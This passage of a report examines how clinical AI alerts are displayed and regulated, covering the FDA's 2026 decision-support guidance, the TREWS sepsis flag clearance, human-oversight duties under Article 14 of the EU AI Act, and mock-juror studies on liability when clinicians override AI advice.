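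The review covered only red alerts, but a yellow alert can matter as much. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She received a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

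### Would the advice work as well without the colours?

Neither study can show whether the colours helped, because no group of clinicians received the same advice in another format. The control groups saw no advice, so any benefit could have come from the model's text, the colours, the pop-ups or the timing, and in the first study also from coaching.

A better test would keep the model and prompts the same and randomly assign clinicians to different displays. One group could see the present version, another the same colours without pop-ups, and a third the same text in a plain list. This would be much easier than measuring treatment failure, because clinicians respond to alerts every day. Detecting a rise in full adherence from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 red alerts in each of two groups, or about 1,600 with the clustering allowance Agweyu and colleagues used to plan their trial. The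 researchers would also need to include enough unsound advice to learn whether a display helped clinicians reject it, but only 42 of the 1,000 alerts in this review were unsafe or inappropriate.

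## What do regulators and courts expect of the display and the clinician?

Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then keep their original decision. Regulators in the United States and the European Union want clinicians to have this freedom. US regulators consider it when deciding which software counts as a medical device, and the EU will require it in the design of high-risk AI. Courts become involved later, when a harmed patient sues.

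### The American test

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current, non-binding guidance. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
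2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also give the clinician information about the specific patient, including whether any data are missing or corrupted. The 2026 version also recommends putting the most relevant facts first to avoid information overload.

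The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its suggestions. It still fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't see which data it used, whether the developers tested it on separate patients, or which variables influenced the result.

A language model can pass if it allows this kind of review, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an FDA town hall in March. The FDA may ask for usability tests if it doubts that clinicians can review the advice, but it does not say which tests would be enough.

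The fourth criterion concerns whether a clinician can check the advice, but a clinician who can check it may still miss a mistake. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations recovered little of the lost accuracy. A developer could therefore satisfy the FDA with a display that rarely helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

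The law is the same as in 2022, but the FDA now interprets it less strictly. This table compares the current guidance with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

| Output | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | No enforcement if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
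| Time-critical alert | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Still a device, mainly because of criterion 4 |

"No enforcement" is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device, even though the FDA does not intend to make its developer meet the requirements for one. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess how far the policy extends.

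In 2022, the FDA argued that automation bias was more likely when software gave one answer instead of a list. Critics replied that the agency was adding conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA has now dropped its argument about single answers. A list can also influence doctors, since merely mentioning diuretics made those in Sivaraman and colleagues' study more likely to consider them.

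The FDA still argues that urgency increases automation bias because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. The only source it cites is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. The argument is plausible, but none of the clinical experiments described earlier varied how much time people had.

The FDA hasn't said how many hours make a decision time-critical. At the FDA's 2022 webinar on *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a researcher from Duke asked for a number, and an official replied that it depended on the condition and the setting. The 2026 guidance treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device function, but at the town hall an official said some other 24-hour predictions might not count as device functions.

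These criteria divide the displays in this report by their data and urgency. Software that predicts deaths 90 days after a lung transplant can fall under the non-enforcement policy. Software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration is a device. Notifications about drug interactions can be entirely exempt from regulation, although clinicians override most of them.

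This test is the same whether a display uses percentages or colours. Replacing a pop-up with a passive red dot probably wouldn't exempt a deterioration model, because the nurse would still have to decide quickly.

### How TREWS became a cleared device

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, had to go through FDA review as a medical device. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, even if the software uses only information from the patient's record. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, applied in March 2025 and received clearance on 30 April 2026.

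The FDA's clearance documents (2026) describe a single flag in the patient's record that reads "Sepsis Risk High". The approved description of its use states that the flag should not be the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it.

The company tested the flag on 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. Software first ruled out visits with no sign of sepsis, and doctors judged the rest.

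| Measure | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by visit | 79.4% (74.2% to 84.6%) |
| Specificity, by visit | 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%) |
| PPV, by flag | 11.7% (10.0% to 13.2%) |

The company's own target was for the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity missed this target and would have had to be about 85% to meet it. The FDA cleared the device anyway after considering all the results together, including the PPV.

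Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, or seven to eight false flags for each correct one. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis, which partly explains the low PPV. A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so the 79.4% is not the share of patients whom TREWS flagged in advance.

This type of clearance, called a 510(k), means that the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TREWS was compared with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which gives a score and one of four risk grades when a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. TREWS monitors every adult patient continuously and shows only a flag. The FDA accepted these differences, but the study didn't test whether clinicians respond better to a flag or to four grades. The company also tested whether users could understand and operate the display, but its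 public summary gives no figures.

Some news reports overstated the FDA's decision. HealthDay (2026) wrote that the FDA had "approved" the tool, and repeated Johns Hopkins' claim that it had reduced deaths by nearly 20%. Approval is a different and usually more demanding process than clearance. The study for the clearance measured how accurately TREWS flagged sepsis, and did not measure deaths.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

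The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an outside body to assess them. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

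- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

To interpret the alert correctly, a nurse on the invented ward would need to know what risk a red dot stands for and how often patients marked red deteriorate. To give her real power to disregard the alert, the hospital would also have to let her close it without a manager's permission. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

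Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to design for. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might count as raising awareness, but the nurse can't use it to identify which alerts are wrong, and she would probably stop reading it if it appeared on every alert. Telling her that three out of four alerts are false would be more useful, although she still wouldn't know which ones.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

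| Type of high-risk AI | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Emergency patient triage is one of the listed uses, so some hospital triage tools may have to comply by the earlier date. Existing products have a grace period, which generally lasts until their developer significantly changes the design.

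Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that from August 2028, developers of medical AI will have to comply with both the EU's medical device rules and its AI Act. Industry groups had wanted only the medical device rules to apply, but the final compromise kept both.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

In American malpractice cases, jurors usually decide whether a doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have. Two experiments tested how AI advice affects that judgement among members of the public, who read short descriptions of invented cases.

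For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the doctor's decision harmed the patient.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave her no similar protection. The researchers concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to discourage doctors from using AI and may even encourage it. However, providing standard care may not protect a doctor who has good reason to reject AI advice.

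In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, that the AI had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Some also learnt how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient's lawyers.

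| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look worse in both cases, but an AI that made the same mistake as he did protected him only slightly, if at all. With roughly 130 people per group, differences smaller than about 10 to 12 percentage points could be due to chance.

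If the AI had found the problem, the error rate participants learnt was its false discovery rate, the share of its positive findings that are wrong. If it had missed the problem, they learnt its false omission rate, the share of its negative findings that are wrong. In the invented ward, the false discovery rate would be 76% for the yellow and red alerts, and the false omission rate would be 1.1% for green.

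In the brain bleed case, disclosing the false discovery rate removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. A radiologist who dismisses a finding looks more reasonable if many of the AI's findings are false. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case and could be due to chance, so disclosing error rates may not always help.

### Few decided cases

These percentages don't predict verdicts. The participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. Many malpractice claims also settle before trial.

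Court decisions offer little guidance so far. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed more than 800 American tort cases involving AI or ordinary software and found few decisions about injuries from AI. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about software, devices and medical guidelines, which are not enough to establish how a court would treat a nurse who dismissed a red dot on a risk display.

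FDA clearance wouldn't settle the question either. A patient's lawyer could argue that the nurse ignored a device the FDA had reviewed. The nurse's lawyer could reply that the FDA-reviewed instructions tell her not to rely on the flag alone, and that 88% of the flags in the company's study were false.

### Do recorded overrides protect clinicians?

Clinicians have good reason to record why they override an alert, because a reason written at the time is better evidence than a memory from years later. A nurse who writes "Examined patient, breathing rate retyped as 20, not 30" shows that she considered the alert and found a specific fault in it. Leaving out the reason may not help her, because the software often logs that she closed the alert, and the log would then show only that she received a warning and dismissed it.

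The opposing argument is that the record makes accepting an alert feel safer than overriding it. Even a careful team overrides a few correct alerts. Only those overrides are likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a court would see them but not the many that spared patients needless care. A nurse who expects this may call the rapid response team against her judgement.

Both experiments partly support this worry, because mock jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected AI advice that turned out to be right. But neither measured whether clinicians change their decisions for fear of a lawsuit. Evidence from drug alerts suggests that recording overrides does not by itself deter clinicians much, since they override most of these alerts even when the software prompts them for a reason. They may be more cautious about overriding an alert that predicts death.

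Fear of liability can also keep the number of alerts high. Kesselheim and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that software companies and hospitals hesitate to remove unhelpful drug alerts partly because a patient might sue over a warning they had removed. Clinicians then have more alerts to override, and each override is recorded.

The kind of reason a clinician records probably matters more than whether the software asks for one. If she chose "will monitor as recommended" and nobody monitored the patient, she might have been better off giving no reason. A short free-text note about the patient is harder to use against her.

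A hospital can make the record fairer by storing, with each override, the alert's threshold and its PPV at the time. Jurors could then see when most similar alerts were false. Information of this kind helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The same figures could hurt a clinician who dismissed an alert that was nearly always right.

Researchers could test this by showing mock jurors the same harmful override with no reason, a reason from a menu, or a specific note, and with or without the alert's PPV. They would also need to test clinicians by randomly varying whether the software records a reason and counting how many sound and unsound alerts the clinicians accept.
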